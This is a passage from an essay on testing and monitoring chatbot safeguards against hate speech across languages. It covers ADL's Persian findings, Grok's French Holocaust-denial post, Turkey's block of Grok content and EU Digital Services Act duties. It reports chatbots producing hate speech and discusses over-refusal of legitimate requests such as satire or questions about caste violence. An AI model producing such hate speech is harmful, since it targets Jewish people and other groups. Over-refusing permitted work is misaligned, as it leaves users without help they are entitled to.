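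ADL suggests that Persian texts repeat such expressions more often than they criticise them, and that models copy this pattern. It also argues that a model that recognises the insult in English almost certainly has the knowledge to recognise it in Persian. This is plausible for large commercial models, but ADL did not test it. A tester could check by asking each model in Persian what the adjective means and whether it demeans anyone.

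In its press release, *AI Chatbots Consistently Fail to Identify and Reject Antisemitism in Persian* (2026), ADL calls on companies to audit their safeguards in every language they support. A small team can run a smaller audit each month by asking a chatbot the same ten questions in Tamil and English about current news. Native speakers should read the untranslated answers and record whether the chatbot wrote hate speech itself or only failed to reject it.

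### Reports, new words and news events

In November 2025, Grok generated a post in French denying that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were built for mass murder. Two days later, the post was still visible and had a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. The Auschwitz Memorial had drawn attention to it on X (Jamaica Gleaner, *France moves against Musk’s Grok chatbot after Holocaust denial claims*, 2025). A later response from Grok described the post as wrong and no longer online, according to DW.

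The cause is unknown. The Paris prosecutor's office said it would examine how the AI works, according to the European Jewish Congress's *French authorities probing Grok AI over “Holocaust-denying comments”*. There is no published comparison with the same question in English, so the case does not show that Grok's safeguards were weaker in French.

The memorial could see the post because Grok answers publicly on X. In a private chat, often only the user sees a hateful answer, so the product needs a report button with instructions in the user's language. Each report should save the conversation and record which versions of the model, the model's instructions and the filter were in use. Someone who reads the language should review it within a fixed time. The number of reports does not measure how often the chatbot fails, because many people will not report. Organised groups may also report counter-speech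 to get it blocked, so reports should never change the filter automatically.

Reports can also reveal new insults, but local organisations that monitor abuse may hear them sooner. The team could ask these organisations for new terms every month, and every week before an election or after communal violence. It should record each term with its date, its target and an example of harmless use. Native speakers can then write new test cases for the term. A small local classifier like Singapore's LionGuard 2 is quick to retrain on such examples, while retraining the chatbot takes longer and requires another full test.

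### When to withdraw a feature

A team under pressure may spend hours debating whether a failure is serious enough to act on. It should therefore write its rules before release and give one person on each shift the authority to apply them. For the Tamil chatbot, they might look like this:

| Event | Immediate action | Condition for going back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An update fails the test | Restore the previous version | The update passes with fresh cases |
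| An ordinary request draws one hateful answer | Test 20 similar requests the same day | None of the 20 draws hate speech |
| Three users report the same kind of hateful answer in a week | Switch off the feature involved | The full test and a native speaker's review find no repeat |
| An answer calls for violence against a group | Switch off the feature within an hour | The team has found the cause and repaired it |
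| Nobody is available to read Tamil reports | Stop automatic public posting in Tamil | A Tamil reader is back on duty |

The numbers are only examples. Switching off one feature, such as rewriting social media posts, is usually better than withdrawing the whole chatbot from Tamil speakers, who may have few alternatives. Features that post publicly need the strictest rules because many people can see a hateful answer before anyone removes it.

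### Insults to officials and the law in Turkey

On 9 July 2025, a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content after authorities said that it had insulted President Erdogan, modern Turkey's founder Atatürk and religious values (Reuters, *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values*, 2025). Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) cites a legal expert who spoke of about 50 posts. Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk’s Grok AI Chatbot for ‘Insulting’ President Erdoğan* describes a ban on the whole chatbot, but the other two reports agree on a narrower order. Mediaite also reports that the answers were in Turkish and followed an update on 6 July. The timing suggests a link with xAI's changes that week but does not prove one.

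Insulting a president is not hate speech as defined here, because holding office is not a protected characteristic. Mocking a religious belief is not hate speech either, unless the text attacks the people who hold it. The July posts about Jews were clearly hate speech. The Turkish order covered insults to politicians and a complaint about religion, and nobody can classify that complaint without reading the posts.

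Turkish law nevertheless makes both kinds of insult a crime, with prison sentences of up to four years, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom. These laws punish speech but do not require companies to test their chatbots in any language. Authorities in such a country may order an operator to block certain answers. The operator should log those answers as legal blocks, separately from hate speech. Otherwise they may be used to train the filter, which could then treat criticism of the president as hateful.

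### Duties in the European Union

Holocaust denial is a crime in France, and the Paris prosecutor added Grok's French post to an existing investigation of X. The case has since grown to include sexual deepfakes. In May 2026, the prosecutor asked judges to place Musk, X and xAI under formal investigation (Reuters, *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X*, 2026). Musk had called the original accusations politically motivated. In late August, the head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation (Noude, *Elon Musk*, 2026).

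The European Union's Digital Services Act puts wider duties on services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in that category (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI has until the end of December to comply and could face fines of up to 6% of its global revenue. The company must assess and reduce the risk that its service spreads illegal content, including illegal hate speech, and limit risks to fundamental rights.

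The Commission is already using the Act against X. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it announced an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform. According to PPC Land, this includes whether X sent the Commission a risk report before introducing functions that could greatly change those risks. Sexualised images of women and children prompted the investigation, but the same duty to assess and reduce risks also covers hate speech. The case was still open in December 2026, when Vergnolle asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) whether Europe needs more AI regulation or better enforcement of the rules it has.

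The Act does not require companies to test their chatbots in each language, but Article 34 does require them to take regional and linguistic aspects into account when they assess risks. A company that had tested only in English would struggle to show that it had done this for French or Latvian users. The article also sets no maximum rate of hateful answers. The published assessments are weak evidence of safety. Scott and Jahangir (2026) point out in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that the assessments do not address whether companies are keeping users safe.

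A small Tamil chatbot would have far fewer than 45 million European users, so these duties would not apply to it. Its operator would still need advice on the criminal law of each country where it offers the product.

### Open models on other people's computers

All this monitoring works only if the operator can see the conversations. If the team in Tamil Nadu publishes its model's weights, anyone can run a copy privately. The team cannot sample those conversations, add a new slur to the filter or switch off a feature, and a repaired version will not replace copies already downloaded. A hateful post made with such a copy may appear on a social network with nothing to connect it to the model.

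The team can still monitor the version it hosts, publish the results of each retest, and give other operators an address for reporting failures. These steps help organisations that want a safe model, but they do not stop someone who downloads the model to write hate speech. Before releasing the weights, the team has to decide whether the benefit to other Tamil developers justifies that risk.

### The free-expression objection

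Rules against hate speech can silence critics and minorities, and the Turkish case shows how easily a government can present insults to its leader as a problem similar to hate speech. FIRE, an American free-speech group, lists the order against Grok alongside other Turkish restrictions on speech. According to The Irish Times, the United States government says the EU unfairly targets American companies and infringes freedom of speech. The Commission replies that its digital laws apply to companies wherever they are based, which addresses the complaint about unfair targeting but not the one about speech.

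A definition of hate speech can help by distinguishing attacks on people from attacks on a government or a religious doctrine, as Meta's does. A team can test whether its safeguards follow this distinction by adding harsh criticism of politicians, parties and religious authorities to its harmless test cases. It should count a refusal to help with a satirical article about a minister, for example, as over-refusal. Where the law allows, it can also publish the number of government orders it receives, so that users can tell political blocking from protection against hate.

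Even with a good definition of hate speech, filters may still block members of minorities, such as Dalits, who describe the abuse they have suffered. People who defend the rules reply that hate speech also silences its targets by driving them out of public discussion. Both can be true, so it is important to compare, for each group, how many harmless requests the filter blocks with how many hateful answers it prevents. A team that does this can at least see when the filter harms a group more than it helps.

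Refusing to write hate speech also restricts a user less than deleting a post does, since the user can still write and publish the text without the chatbot. This argument is weaker when the user wants information. A student who cannot get an answer about caste violence from the chatbot may not easily find one elsewhere in Tamil.

A chatbot can often add context instead of refusing. ADL says it does not want developers to police ordinary Persian, only to have their models apply in Persian the knowledge they show in English. The chatbot could answer the question and mention that the adjective demeans Jewish people. Some Persian speakers might find this patronising, especially if they used the word without thinking of its origin, so the note should be short and native speakers should help word it. Users also need a way to appeal when the product blocks them, and someone who knows the language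 and the local politics should decide the appeal.
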